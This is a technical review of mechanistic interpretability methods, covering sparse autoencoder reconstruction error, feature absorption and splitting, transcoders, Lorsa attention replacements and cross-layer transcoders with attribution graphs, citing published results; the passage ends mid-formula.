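Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4's residual stream, five-sixths of the way through the network. When they put its reconstructions back into the model, the loss rose to that of a model trained with 10 percent of GPT-4's pretraining compute. By a far more lenient measure, which uses zero ablation as the baseline, the same SAE recovered 98.2 percent of the loss.

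A wider SAE would do better, but perhaps only up to a point. Gao and colleagues found that their scaling curves fitted much better with a constant term, an error that would remain however many latents they added. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found a similar pattern for Gemma 2 9B. Shi and colleagues give the fitted curve for the fraction of variance unexplained, with n latents, as:

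FVU = 0.186 + 2.708 n^(−0.317)

On this curve, increasing the number of latents from 16,000 to a million lowers the unexplained fraction from 0.31 to 0.22. The floor of 0.186 is extrapolated beyond the widths anyone tested and applies to one SAE training method at one layer.

Engels and colleagues call the unexplained part "dark matter." They tried to predict each SAE's error vector from the original activation with a single linear map, which they tested on held-out activations. The map explained 15 to 72 percent of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. A similar linear prediction of the error's squared length explained 70 to 95 percent of its variance.

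If an SAE had failed to learn some features, its errors would be partly predictable from the activation. Whenever such a feature was active, its direction would be missing from the reconstruction, and a linear readout of the activation could often detect the feature. Components that are active on most inputs (dense structure) could also make the errors predictable, because a sparsity penalty discourages the SAE from representing them.

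The part of the error that a linear map could not predict may be harder to remove by making SAEs bigger. In the middle layers that Engels and colleagues studied most closely, it stayed roughly constant as the SAEs grew wider at a fixed L0. Larger SAEs also made their biggest errors on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones. New SAEs trained on the unpredictable part reconstructed it less well than SAEs trained on the predictable part, and their latents were less interpretable. Both parts raised the model's loss in proportion to their size.

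Researchers have disagreed about whether SAE errors are unusually damaging. Gurnee found in 2024 that they raised the loss more than random changes of the same size. Later work by Heimersheim and Mendel, and by Lee and Heimersheim, replaced the random changes with changes in the direction of the difference between two real activations, and the gap disappeared. This suggests that models are more sensitive to changes in directions they normally use, though the SAE errors are still just as large.

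### Circuits with an unexplained part

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used SAE latents as the units of circuits. Wherever they inserted an SAE, they added an error node equal to h − ĥ. They estimated each node's effect on a behaviour and kept the nodes with the largest effects.

On the subject-verb agreement benchmark, circuits of about 100 latents accounted for most of the behaviour of Pythia-70M, a small language model, and needed far fewer units than circuits of neurons. But Shi and colleagues point out that the circuits Marks and colleagues interpreted were smaller, with a faithfulness of 0.21. Removing the error nodes from the residual stream severely disrupted the model, although removing those for attention and MLP outputs disrupted it less. Much of what made the larger circuits work was therefore unexplained.

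In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, the interpretability researcher agarriga defends error nodes as a useful warning. If the latents describe a behaviour well, the error node will have little effect on it and drop out of the circuit. Otherwise, the error node will be obviously important. This is a good reason to include error nodes and to distrust a circuit in which they are important, but it helps less in working out what the missing computation is.

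Partial circuits can still be useful. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to predict people's professions from Pythia-70M's activations, on data where gender predicted profession perfectly. The classifier learned to rely on gender, and on balanced data its accuracy was 24.4 percent for the group it classified worst. A person then read the 67 latents in the classifier's circuit and removed 55 that seemed irrelevant to profession. This raised accuracy for the worst group to 76.0 percent, while removing 55 random latents left it at 24.4 percent. The person had to know which cue to remove but did not need to explain the rest of the model.

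### Variance is a poor guide to use

Like FVU, the SAE loss does not measure whether later layers use the information. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, therefore trained SAEs to preserve the model's outputs. Their end-to-end method replaces the activation with the SAE's reconstruction, runs the rest of the frozen model, and trains the SAE to minimise a sparsity penalty plus the KL divergence between the original and resulting output distributions. A second version also penalises differences from the original activations at later layers.

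They compared three SAEs at one layer of GPT-2 small, each with 46,080 latents at the start of training:

| Trained to match | Active latents per token | Latents in use | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations at the same layer | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Outputs only | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Outputs and later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The standard SAE needed about twice as many active latents to reach a similar loss, which suggests that many of them represent details the model barely uses. For example, when Braun and colleagues mapped a later layer's latents by similarity, one region contained 593 latents from the standard SAE and 2 from the version trained on outputs and later activations. The latents in this region all pointed away from the direction in which the model's activations varied most.

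Most of the variance in that direction came from extreme values at the first token. At all other positions, Braun and colleagues replaced the component along that direction with its value from another text, which changed the outputs by a KL divergence of only 0.01, less than for any of the other 29 directions they tested. The standard SAE was reproducing a real pattern in the activations that had little effect on the model's outputs.

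When SAEs were trained on outputs alone, two runs from different random starting points learned quite different latents, and the activations in later layers were much further from the originals than with a standard SAE. At one layer, excluding the first token, the reconstructed vectors were on average only 15 percent as long as the originals. The model could still produce similar outputs because it rescales the residual stream before each layer processes it. The SAE had good behavioural fidelity, but the model was probably computing its outputs differently.

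Penalising differences in later layers' activations mostly fixed this. Latents were again similar across runs, and later activations were about as close to the originals as with a standard SAE. The end-to-end methods took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train. Matching activations at every later layer is still a form of reconstruction fidelity, and it cannot establish that each later step uses the same information as before.

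### Splitting and absorption

Even when all the relevant information survives, the latents may divide it up differently from the model. Suppose the clock-face SAE gains a fourth latent pointing to 2 o'clock, the direction of the activation when A and B are active together. If the encoder weights are twice the feature directions and each encoder bias is −1, the new latent reconstructs "A and B" perfectly by itself, with a penalty of 0.1. Even a perfect encoder that used the true features would have to activate two latents and incur a penalty of 0.2. A dictionary with a latent for the combination therefore has a lower loss, but its latent for A is inactive whenever B is also active.

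Absorption happens when one feature implies another. For example, the word "short" always begins with S. If one latent tracked "short" and another tracked "begins with S", both would activate on the word. But the "short" latent can add both features' directions to the output by itself, so that the "begins with S" latent stays off. Chanin and others proved that this lowers the L1 penalty without changing the reconstruction, even when the two directions are at right angles. Absorption therefore doesn't require superposition.

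They also found this case in Gemma 2 2B. A latent for words beginning with S worked well overall but did not activate on "short", where a latent specific to that word was active. Removing the specific latent reduced the model's logit margin for the correct first letter by more than 6, while no other latent had an effect above 0.5. Across many SAEs, the average absorption rate reached about 35 percent on this spelling task, and rose with width and sparsity. The rate depends on several thresholds set by hand, so it may be quite different for other kinds of feature.

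Splitting is the tendency of one latent in a small SAE to become several narrower ones in a large SAE. In GPT-2 small, Braun and colleagues found that the standard SAE had latents for "led by", "Posted by" and "killed by", while the version trained on outputs and later activations had latents for "by" in general. The narrower latents could reflect real distinctions in the model, which may well treat someone who wrote an article differently from someone who led an expedition.

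They could also be a product of the loss. Makelov and others tested this with artificial data containing two features, each a cloud of points in 100 dimensions. For almost every penalty they tried, a dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed latents had a lower loss than the best dictionary of two. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide SAE could give every possible activation its own latent and reconstruct everything perfectly with one active latent per token, without revealing any structure.

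Narrow SAEs instead merge correlated features into a single latent, and no width avoids both problems. In SAEBench, a 2025 comparison of more than 200 SAEs, widening the dictionary from about 4,000 latents to 65,000 improved reconstruction and automated interpretability scores for every design, but worsened absorption for every design except Matryoshka.

Leask and others investigated whether latents are basic units by training a second SAE on the 49,152 decoder directions of an SAE for GPT-2 small. The second SAE explained 55 percent of the variance in these directions, using about four active latents for each. Many latents may therefore be compounds of simpler parts, although this test used only the decoder's weights and did not check whether the model uses the simpler parts separately.

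### Disagreement between training runs

The evidence suggests that SAEs trained with different random seeds learn more similar latents than people sometimes suppose. Leask and others found that 94 percent of the latents in one small SAE had a counterpart in a second run with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, though several latents could share a counterpart. Braun and colleagues found that standard SAEs learned similar latents across runs, unlike SAEs trained on outputs alone.

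Gerasimov and others (2026) studied the latents that don't reappear from one training run to the next. In their experiments, the stable latents carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The unstable ones had weak effects and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text. As a group, though, the unstable latents occupied similar low-dimensional subspaces in each run, as if each run had produced different axes for the same space. If this is right, researchers can sometimes trust a group of latents without trusting the label on any one of them.

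Stability can also come from how the experiment is set up. Brzozowski and Chung (2026) found that the training runs of "archetypal" SAEs, which had seemed unusually stable, all began from the same starting point. The advantage disappeared when each run had an independent starting point.

### Random networks and random directions

In 2025 Heap and others trained SAEs on language models with random weights and had another language model write descriptions of the latents. This method seemed to work about as well as it does on trained models, which looks like evidence against SAEs.

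agarriga thinks the result says more about the automatic descriptions than about SAEs, and expects them to improve as language models write more specific ones. Tests with known answers give this reply some support. In their chess study, Karvonen and others also trained SAEs and used the latents to reconstruct the board. The best SAEs scored 0.85, compared with 0.01 for SAEs on a randomly initialised model. They also did worse than simple supervised classifiers, which scored 0.98 on the trained model, so a good deal of information about the board was present but missing from the latents.

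Korznikov and others instead kept the trained model and froze part of the SAE at random values, or stopped its directions from moving far from their starting points:

| Test | Fully trained SAE | Frozen or constrained SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting when a latent is active from its description | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a named concept with one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact by editing latents | 0.72 | 0.73 |

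These numbers matter because researchers have often cited such scores as evidence that SAEs find a model's features. But they don't hold for every test. When concepts were detected with five latents instead of one, the trained SAEs' advantage grew to between 3.0 and 7.9 percent of their score. Makelov and others found that SAEs with frozen random decoders did markedly worse than fully trained ones at reproducing the effect of a changed name by editing only a few latents.

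### What the identifiability theorems establish

A set of features is identifiable if the data and the assumptions leave only one possible answer, apart from trivial changes such as reordering the latents. In classical compressed sensing, if at most k of d features are active, a vector of roughly k log(d/k) dimensions can be enough to recover them exactly. This result assumes that the feature directions are already known and suitably arranged, and recovery uses an optimisation procedure for each input. It does not directly apply to an SAE, which has to learn the directions and whose encoder makes only one pass.

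Theoretical results on whether SAEs recover the true features are mixed. Chen and others (2025) proved that one variant does if the activations come from a particular statistical model. Cui and others (2025) showed that, in the cases they analysed, the lowest-loss solution contains the true features only under strict conditions on sparsity. Tang and others (2026) showed how the training objective can allow several solutions and can lead to absorption and dead latents.

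The guarantees assume that activations are sparse sums of fixed directions, and nobody knows how closely real models fit that description. Some language models represent the days of the week as points around a circle, which one direction cannot capture. However, a circle can also arise from several correlated one-dimensional features compressed into a few dimensions. The negative theorems apply only to specified objectives and kinds of data, so they don't prove that every trained SAE has the wrong features.

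### Where SAEs stand in 2026

Enthusiasm for SAEs has fallen since 2024. agarriga describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved from SAEs to probes, which are classifiers trained to detect a named property, and how Sharkey's group turned to decomposing weights. agarriga estimates that SAEs still explain only about 80 percent of the variance in activations, but considers the loss of enthusiasm an overcorrection and would like to see more engineering work, such as using information from earlier tokens to choose latents.

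Much of the disappointment with SAEs comes from comparisons with simpler methods. In 2025 Wu and others tested ways of steering Gemma 2 models towards 500 concepts, scoring the results from 0 to 2 for fluency, instruction-following and presence of the concept. Prompting scored 0.894, adding the average difference between activations with and without the concept scored 0.239, and steering with SAE latents scored 0.165. Supervised methods also beat SAEs at detecting the concepts. Kantamneni and others tried settings where SAEs might have had an advantage, such as scarce or mislabelled data, and found that logistic regression did better on average in all of them.

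Part of the gap in steering came from choosing the wrong latents. When Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replaced the automatic labels with supervised selection, SAE steering performed almost as well as a standard fine-tuning method, but still worse than prompting. Even with the right latent, an edit can still damage the output. Cassano and others (2026) used SAEs to erase concepts from image generators and found visible defects in 43 to 61 percent of the images, compared with 1 or 2 percent normally. When they used one SAE's latents only to locate the concept, and replaced the affected parts of the image representation by other means, the defect rate fell from 57 to 16 percent.

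Most of these comparisons begin with an already named concept, which favours supervised methods. The better argument for SAEs is that they can suggest concepts nobody thought to look for. In 2024 Templeton and others found latents in Claude 3 Sonnet that seemed to respond to deception, flattery and security flaws in code, and increasing their activations changed the model's outputs accordingly. These were selected successes, and Templeton and others expected the model to have orders of magnitude more features than they had found. The benchmarks that Shi and colleagues review do not measure the value of this kind of discovery.

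## Replacing layers one at a time with transcoders

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) do not show how the latents at one point in a network produce the latents at the next. This is hard to work out for two SAEs on either side of an MLP block, because paths through the block pass through its neurons.

### Why SAE latents are hard to link

Suppose a and b are the values of two latents before the block, and a neuron in the block computes ReLU(a + b − 1). A latent after the block equals this neuron's output. Raising a from 0 to 1 raises the later latent by 1 if b is 1, but has no effect if b is 0, so the link from a to the later latent has no fixed strength. Real cases are more complicated because an SAE latent usually involves many neurons, each with its own threshold.

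Researchers can measure the link between two latents on one input, for example by multiplying the earlier latent's value z by ∂z′/∂z, the rate at which the later latent z′ responds to it. But both factors change with the input. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* gives the example of a latent for Polish surnames that activates a later latent on one text. The measurement doesn't show whether English surnames would also activate the later latent, or whether the Polish-surname latent sometimes fires when the later one doesn't. Averaging over many texts shows the general tendency but not how much the link matters on any one text.

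### Imitating the block

A transcoder bypasses the neurons by predicting the block's output directly from its input h:

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

TC(h) = W_dec z + b_dec

Training minimises:

Loss = ‖MLP(h) − TC(h)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The only important difference between a transcoder and a basic SAE is that the transcoder's target is the output of the MLP block it replaces. A transcoder is also an MLP block, but it is much wider and has few latents active at a time. As in an SAE, each latent i has an encoder direction eᵢ, a row of W_enc, and a decoder direction dᵢ, a column of W_dec.

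Suppose latent i belongs to the transcoder for an early layer and latent j to the transcoder for a later one. When latent i has the value zᵢ, it adds zᵢdᵢ to the stream. Layers only ever add to the stream, so the later transcoder receives:

h = zᵢdᵢ + r

Here r is everything else in the stream, including the token's initial vector and the outputs of other latents and attention heads. Before applying its ReLU, latent j computes:

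eⱼ·h + bⱼ = zᵢ(dᵢ·eⱼ) + eⱼ·r + bⱼ

The first term on the right is latent i's direct contribution to latent j. If latent i has an activation of 2 and the dot product dᵢ·eⱼ is 0.3, the contribution is 0.6. If the activation is 5 on another input, the contribution is 1.5. Only the activation depends on the input, so a researcher can calculate the dot product from the weights without running the model.

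The same calculation can show which tokens would directly activate a latent, by taking the dot product of the latent's encoder direction with every token's initial vector. For one latent in the first layer of GPT-2 small, the top tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which are all endings of European surnames.

Links can also cross from one token to another through an attention head. For these links, the contribution is the head's attention weight between the two positions, multiplied by the dot product of eⱼ and the vector the head would copy.

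*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* tested these links by using them to infer what a latent responds to, without looking at any text that activates it. For one latent in GPT-2 small, the links led back to semicolons, years, surnames and an opening bracket. The researchers guessed that the latent fires on semicolons inside academic citations, then checked the examples that activate it most strongly and found "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)". This is decent evidence that the links pick out real influences, although the study reports only a handful of such cases.

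### What the link leaves out

The 0.3 in the example describes the two transcoders. The original blocks contain neither latent, so the number applies to the original model only to the extent that the transcoders imitate it well. Shi and colleagues point out that the result has no bound on how much a transcoder's errors could distort a link.

The formula also assumes that latent j is active. If the rest of the stream contributes 0.9 and the bias is −1, latent j has a value of 0.6 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.5. If the rest of the stream contributes only 0.2, the total is −0.2, so the ReLU sets it to zero and latent i's contribution of 0.6 has no effect downstream. Even in the first case, removing latent i lowers latent j by 0.5 rather than 0.6, because latent j can't fall below zero.

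Links through attention heads treat the attention weights as fixed, so they can show that a head copied information about a surname from an earlier word, but not why the head attended to that word. The simple formula also omits the normalisation step, which divides the stream by a number that varies with the input. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) fixes this number at its value for the input under study, which keeps the calculation exact for that input.

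*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* tests, in one case study, how well a transcoder's latents can stand in for an MLP block. Given "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", GPT-2 small favours two-digit endings above 37, and earlier work had traced much of this preference to one MLP block. The researchers replaced that block with a transcoder and kept only the latents whose activations varied most across 100 such prompts. A handful of latents recovered most of the original performance, and reaching the same level took far fewer latents than neurons. Performance dropped sharply when they added the 24th latent, which raised all the endings about equally. The transcoder never matched the original block on this task.

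### Swapping one layer, then the next

A transcoder has the same inputs and outputs as the block it imitates, so researchers can test it by replacing that block, running the rest of the model unchanged, and measuring the rise in loss. If they restore the block before testing the next one, they measure how good each transcoder is by itself. To measure how well a model made of transcoders would work, they have to leave each substitute in place as they add the next.

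Good scores on the first test don't guarantee good scores on the second, because errors accumulate in the residual stream. If each of 16 transcoders adds an error vector of length 1, the sum has a length of about 4 when the errors point in unrelated directions and 16 when they all point the same way. Later layers can also magnify or partly cancel these errors. And because each transcoder was trained on the original model's activations, it may be less accurate on the slightly different inputs it receives once earlier layers have been replaced.

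Ameisen and others (2025), whose results Shi and colleagues review, gave each layer of an 18-layer language model its own transcoder and used error nodes to supply whatever the transcoders missed. They then traced influence from the input tokens to the output. At a typical step, about 78 percent of the influence came from latents or tokens and the rest from error nodes. But only 37 percent of the total influence ran from the tokens to the output without involving an error node. The average path had 3.7 steps, and 0.78 to the power of 3.7 is about 0.40, so compounding a modest gap at each step is enough to explain most of the shortfall. Partly for this reason, researchers developed transcoders whose latents write to several layers, which makes the paths shorter.

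Mazur and colleagues studied FLUX.1[schnell], an image generator that processes the prompt and the image in two parallel streams. They trained 32 transcoders, one for each stream in 16 layers, and traced the value of a chosen latent back to earlier parts of the model. They found large gaps in the explanations of image-stream latents. Earlier latents accounted for 46 percent of the value and error nodes for 30 percent, though some of that 30 percent came from cutting the search short rather than from the transcoders. For text-stream latents, earlier latents accounted for 84 percent.

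Both studies measured attribution with the error nodes in place, so their percentages don't measure how much the output would degrade if the transcoders ran without them. The error nodes make the substitute's output identical to the original model's on the input under study, however good or bad the transcoders are. The error nodes also keep their values from the original run, so they may be wrong once a researcher edits an upstream latent.

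Researchers testing an explanation can avoid most of the accumulated error by replacing only the layer that contains the latent they want to edit. Mazur and colleagues did this in FLUX.1[schnell], which generates an image in four steps, and judged the effect on the finished image. Suppressing latents for "cat" in the text stream during the first two steps removed the cat from 72.2 percent of images, while suppressing them during the last two steps never removed it. Because all the other layers were the original ones, the result is some evidence about the original model.

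They also tested whether the links add anything to a simple list of active latents. The model tends to draw objects in their usual colours, so a prompt for a white stop sign often produces a red one. The team suppressed a latent for red in the image stream, plus three others chosen in different ways:

| How the three other latents were chosen | Requested colour | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| None, unedited model | 36.2% | 0.8% |
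| None, red latent only | 56.2% | 0.0% |
| Most active on the prompt | 64.2% | 0.4% |
| Often active together with the red latent | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| Linked to the red latent | 82.1% | 13.8% |

The links produced the requested colour slightly more often than co-activation did, but the difference was not statistically significant. Their clearer advantage was damaging fewer objects. One person labelled the images, and the gap in damage was smaller when a vision-language model labelled the same images. So the links seem to carry some information that activations alone do not, but the benefit on this task was modest.

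### Transcoders against SAEs

Published comparisons disagree about whether transcoders are less accurate than SAEs. Lower accuracy would be reasonable to expect because a transcoder's task is harder. It has to compute the block's output from the block's input, while an SAE is given the output and only has to compress it.

*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* compared transcoders with SAEs trained on the output of the same MLP block, in GPT-2 small and two Pythia models. With the same number of active latents, transcoders raised the model's loss by as much as SAEs or less, and their advantage seemed to grow with model size. But the researchers tuned the learning rate on transcoders and reused it for the SAEs, and they acknowledge that better-tuned SAEs might have outperformed the transcoders. They also inspected 50 latents of each kind without knowing which was which, and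 judged 41 transcoder latents and 38 SAE latents interpretable, a difference too small to mean much.

According to Shi and colleagues, the developers of the Gemma Scope SAEs found the opposite, with transcoders strictly worse than SAEs on MLP outputs in all six layers they tested in Gemma 2 2B. The developers listed tuning as a possible reason for the disagreement, this time because SAEs had received more attention. Mazur and colleagues later used the same architecture and training set-up for both methods in the image generator. Transcoders did about as well as SAEs or slightly better at three layers in each of the two streams.

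All of these studies measure how closely the substitute matches the block's output, but none can check whether the latents are the right ones. To make this check possible, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, in *Sparse Transformer* (October 2026), built a five-layer language model trained on simple children's stories. Each MLP block has 8,192 neurons, of which a TopK rule leaves 8 active for each token, so the block's output is exactly the sum of 8 known vectors, each multiplied by its neuron's value. The neurons are also fairly easy to interpret. Short descriptions predicted with an accuracy of 0.866 when a neuron was active, compared with 0.605 for an ordinary model with the same loss and 0.5 for guessing.

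The team trained transcoders and SAEs with 8,192 latents each on the middle layer. For each neuron, they found the latent whose decoder direction had the highest cosine similarity to the neuron's output vector, then averaged these similarities. Error in the table is the fraction of variance unexplained.

| Sparsity rule | Transcoder error | SAE error | Transcoder similarity | SAE similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
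| TopK, 8 active | 0.009 | 0.036 | 0.709 | 0.464 |
| TopK, 4 active | 0.024 | 0.068 | 0.661 | 0.378 |
| TopK, 16 active | 0.007 | 0.025 | 0.720 | 0.469 |
| BatchTopK, 8 on average | 0.010 | 0.045 | 0.701 | 0.411 |
| Matryoshka, 8 on average | 0.036 | 0.053 | 0.559 | 0.365 |

Transcoders outperformed SAEs on every measure in every configuration. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to what each method has to reproduce. An SAE can do well with any set of directions that combine conveniently into the block's outputs, even if the block doesn't use them. A transcoder also has to predict from the input when each direction is needed, which rules out many sets that the block doesn't use. The result is striking because this model should suit SAEs unusually well. Its outputs are sparse sums of fixed directions, and the SAE had exactly enough latents to represent every direction.

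However, the model also suits transcoders, because the block being imitated is a wide, sparse layer of nearly the same form as a transcoder, while an ordinary MLP block is narrow and dense. Changing the sparsity rule makes the match less exact, as the team notes, but the block still selects neurons by taking dot products with its input, as a transcoder does. The team also trained a dense block with 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse one, and found that a typical dense neuron mixed about 150 of the original neurons. Training a transcoder on that dense block and checking whether it recovers the 8,192 original neurons would be a harder and more realistic test.

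Even the transcoders could have low error without closely matching the block's neurons. With 8 active latents, the transcoder reproduced 99 percent of the variance in the block's output, but the average similarity was only 0.71 for the vectors that the neurons write and 0.56 for the directions that they read. Part of the gap may come from rarely active neurons, which count as much as any other in the average but contribute little to the error.

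### Giving each part more to do

A transcoder latent can only add a multiple of one fixed direction to the output. Several newer substitutes are meant to match the original block more closely by relaxing this restriction.

A skip transcoder, which Paulo and others introduced in 2025, adds a linear path from input to output:

TC(h) = W_dec z + W_skip h + b_dec

The latents then have to account only for what a linear map can't do. With the same number of latents, the lowest achievable error is no higher than an ordinary transcoder's, since setting W_skip to zero gives back an ordinary transcoder. Links between latents still have fixed strengths because W_skip doesn't change with the input, but a latent's output can now reach a later latent either directly or through W_skip in any layer between them. The drawback is that W_skip acts on every input and is not divided into interpretable parts.

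Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*, argue that latents with one direction each are too limited to reproduce a dense layer accurately. Their method, Mixture of Decoders, expands the layer into tens of thousands of sublayers, only a few of which are active at a time. Each sublayer applies its own full-rank linear transformation, and a compact factorisation of the weights makes so many sublayers possible. In language models with up to 3 billion parameters, Mixture of Decoders matched the original more closely than transcoders did at the same sparsity. On tests of concept detection and steering, its sublayers seemed about as specialised as the units that other methods learn.

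That improves behavioural fidelity, but counting active parts overstates the sublayers' advantage. An active transcoder latent only adds a multiple of a fixed direction to the output, while an active sublayer transforms a whole vector. A label for when the sublayer is active leaves most of that transformation unexplained.

In preliminary work, Lindsey and others have proposed an intermediate method, mixtures of linear transforms. The idea came from their study of how a model adds numbers, where they found a separate transcoder-like latent for each sum, like the entries in a lookup table. The model may work this way, or the pattern may arise only because each latent can write just one fixed direction. In the proposed method, each part is active on a small share of inputs and applies a low-rank linear map, which uses only a few directions of its input. One such part could in principle handle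 many sums. Shi and colleagues note that these parts have no feature directions of their own, so researchers would have to combine them with another method that describes the inputs and outputs.

### Replacing attention as well

All the substitutes so far leave attention heads as they are. Low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa, does for an attention layer roughly what a transcoder does for an MLP block. It replaces the layer's heads with thousands of much simpler units, of which only a few are active at each position. The value of one unit at position i is:

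zᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ (w_V·xⱼ)

The Lorsa unit reads a single number, w_V·xⱼ, from each position j, sums these numbers weighted by its own attention weights Aᵢⱼ, and writes the total along one fixed direction. The single quantity it copies should be easier to name than the whole vector an ordinary head copies.

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin et al., 2026) combines Lorsa with transcoders to decompose all 15 layers of a Leela Chess Zero network, which represents each of the 64 squares as a token. Each layer was given 16,384 transcoder latents and 16,384 Lorsa units, with 30 of each active per square. For every replacement, the average length of the error was less than 0.3 times that of the original output, and the explained variance was above 0.6. Lorsa did worst in the middle layers.

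A transcoder can have a relative error of 0.3 and an explained variance of only 0.6 on the same layer. If a large part of the layer's output is the same on every input, the transcoder can reproduce that part easily, which keeps the relative error small. Explained variance counts only what changes between inputs, and some transcoders may have missed up to 40 percent of that variation. Both figures are for individual layers, so they don't show how well the network would play with every layer replaced.

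To trace how the network chooses a move, Lin and colleagues edited one latent or unit at a time in the original network, which avoids accumulated error. In one position, White could checkmate by taking a pawn on h7 with the queen, which a bishop on d3 would protect. The network gave this move a probability of only 28.8 percent. Three Lorsa units appeared to carry information about the bishop's control of h7 between d3 and h7. Blocking that transfer lowered the probability only to 23.4 percent, and the team attributes the small drop to similar units in other layers. Reversing the units' contributions, by subtracting twice their normal output, lowered the probability to 0.7 percent. The reversal shows that the network responds strongly to the directions of these outputs, but blocking the transfer better indicates how much the network normally relies on these three units.

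In another edit, removing a latent that detected White's own pawn on g2 raised the probability of checkmate to 90.6 percent. Taking the pawn off the board raised it to 91.7 percent. In both cases, the probabilities of the two main alternatives fell to about 1 percent or less. This is good evidence that the team interpreted the latent correctly. But the latent is in the first layer, where removing it is nearly the same as changing the input, so the agreement is weaker evidence for the team's account of the later steps.

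### Skipping over the layers

Vision transformers are a practical problem for all of these methods because they divide an image into hundreds of patches, and a circuit that tracks every connection between patches is too big for a person to read. Kim, Kim and colleagues, in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, simplify the problem by decomposing only the residual stream and leaving attention and MLP blocks out of the explanation. They train an SAE on the stream at each layer, average each latent over all patches, and estimate how strongly latents in one layer affect latents in the next.

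The strength of a link from latent u to latent d is approximately:

I(u → d) = (∂m/∂d)(∂d/∂u)(u − u₀)

Here m is the score for the image's class relative to the other classes, and u₀ is the median value of u. The formula multiplies u's distance from its median by the effect of u on d, and then by the effect of d on the score. The method starts from the latents that matter most in the last layer and works backwards, keeping those with the strongest links to latents it has already chosen. It also corrects the gradients, which are noisy in vision transformers, and this correction made a large difference to the results.

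They tested the circuits on 1,500 images and three models, averaging the scores over circuits of different sizes. The ranges below cover the three models:

| Test | Chosen circuits | Random circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness: score that remains with only the circuit | 82–94% | 27–30% |
| Necessity: score lost when the circuit is removed | 99.6–99.8% | 78–90% |
| Causality: drop in later circuit latents when earlier ones are removed | 54–55% | 31–36% |

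The faithfulness scores are impressive, but the necessity scores are weaker evidence than they appear, because removing random latents did almost as much damage. The causality test comes closest to measuring mechanistic fidelity, since it checks whether the latents in the circuit drive one another. The chosen circuits did clearly better than random ones, but removing a circuit's latents in one layer still left almost half of the activation in its later latents. The links between latents also come from gradients on a single image, so they lack the fixed strengths that make transcoders useful. They show that one latent affected another on that image, but not what the layer between them did.

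## Cross-layer transcoders and the circuits traced through them

When every layer has its own transcoder, the transcoders often learn the same feature many times. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) give the example of the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which a language model should complete with "Denmark". With one transcoder per layer, their explanation contained a seven-step path made up entirely of latents for Copenhagen, each activating the next.

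This repetition may reflect something the model really does. In many models the norm of the residual stream grows with depth, and each layer reads the stream only after normalisation has rescaled it. If the norm doubles, something an early layer wrote once is half as large in a later layer's input. The model can keep that information usable by writing it again in later layers, and each per-layer transcoder then needs its own latent to represent that write.

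### One latent, many layers

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can represent all of this rewriting with one latent, which reads the stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. If h_ℓ is the input to the MLP block at layer ℓ and y_ℓ is the block's output, the CLT computes:

z_ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc,ℓ h_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = Σ_{k ≤ ℓ} W_{k→ℓ} z_k

The first line gives the values of the latents at layer ℓ. The second rebuilds the block's output from those latents and the latents at all earlier layers, with a separate decoder matrix W_{k→ℓ} for each pair of layers. Researchers train all the layers together to minimise:

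Loss = Σ_ℓ ‖y_ℓ − ŷ_ℓ‖² + λ Σᵢ tanh(c‖wᵢ‖zᵢ)

The second sum covers every latent i in every layer, and wᵢ is the vector formed by joining all of that latent's decoder vectors end to end. The constants λ and c set the strength and shape of the penalty. The tanh function rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so the penalty is roughly a count of active latents.

Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest CLT for the research model had 10 million latents, with an average of 88 active per token across all layers, and a normalised reconstruction error of 11.5 percent. A CLT for Haiku with 30 million latents, 235 of them active per token, had an error of 21.7 percent.

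The extra decoders mean a CLT takes a lot of compute to train. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training one with 5 million latents for Gemma 2 9B would take about 3,800 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip. But a CLT needs fewer latents than a set of per-layer transcoders, and with equal training compute it did as well or better on their measures.

### Running the whole model on the substitute

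The obvious way to test a CLT's fidelity is to replace every MLP block with the CLT's reconstruction and run the model. With the largest CLT for the 18-layer model, the most likely next token matched the original's on 50 percent of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues kept only prompts that the original completed correctly with less than 80 percent confidence. These are harder than average, so agreement on ordinary text would probably be higher. The CLT beat per-layer transcoders, but matching half the time on these prompts still makes it a poor substitute for the original model.

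Ameisen and colleagues therefore trace circuits through a corrected version, which they build afresh for each prompt and call the local replacement model.

### Building an attribution graph

One of their prompts is "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with "DAG". To explain the completion, they first run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, the numbers its normalisation steps divide by, and the output of every MLP block.

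They then swap in the CLT, freeze the attention patterns and normalisation divisors at their recorded values, and add a constant error node at every layer and token position.

After this, the only nonlinear steps left are the latents' own thresholds. The strength of the edge from a source latent s to a target latent t is:

A(s→t) = z_s w(s→t)

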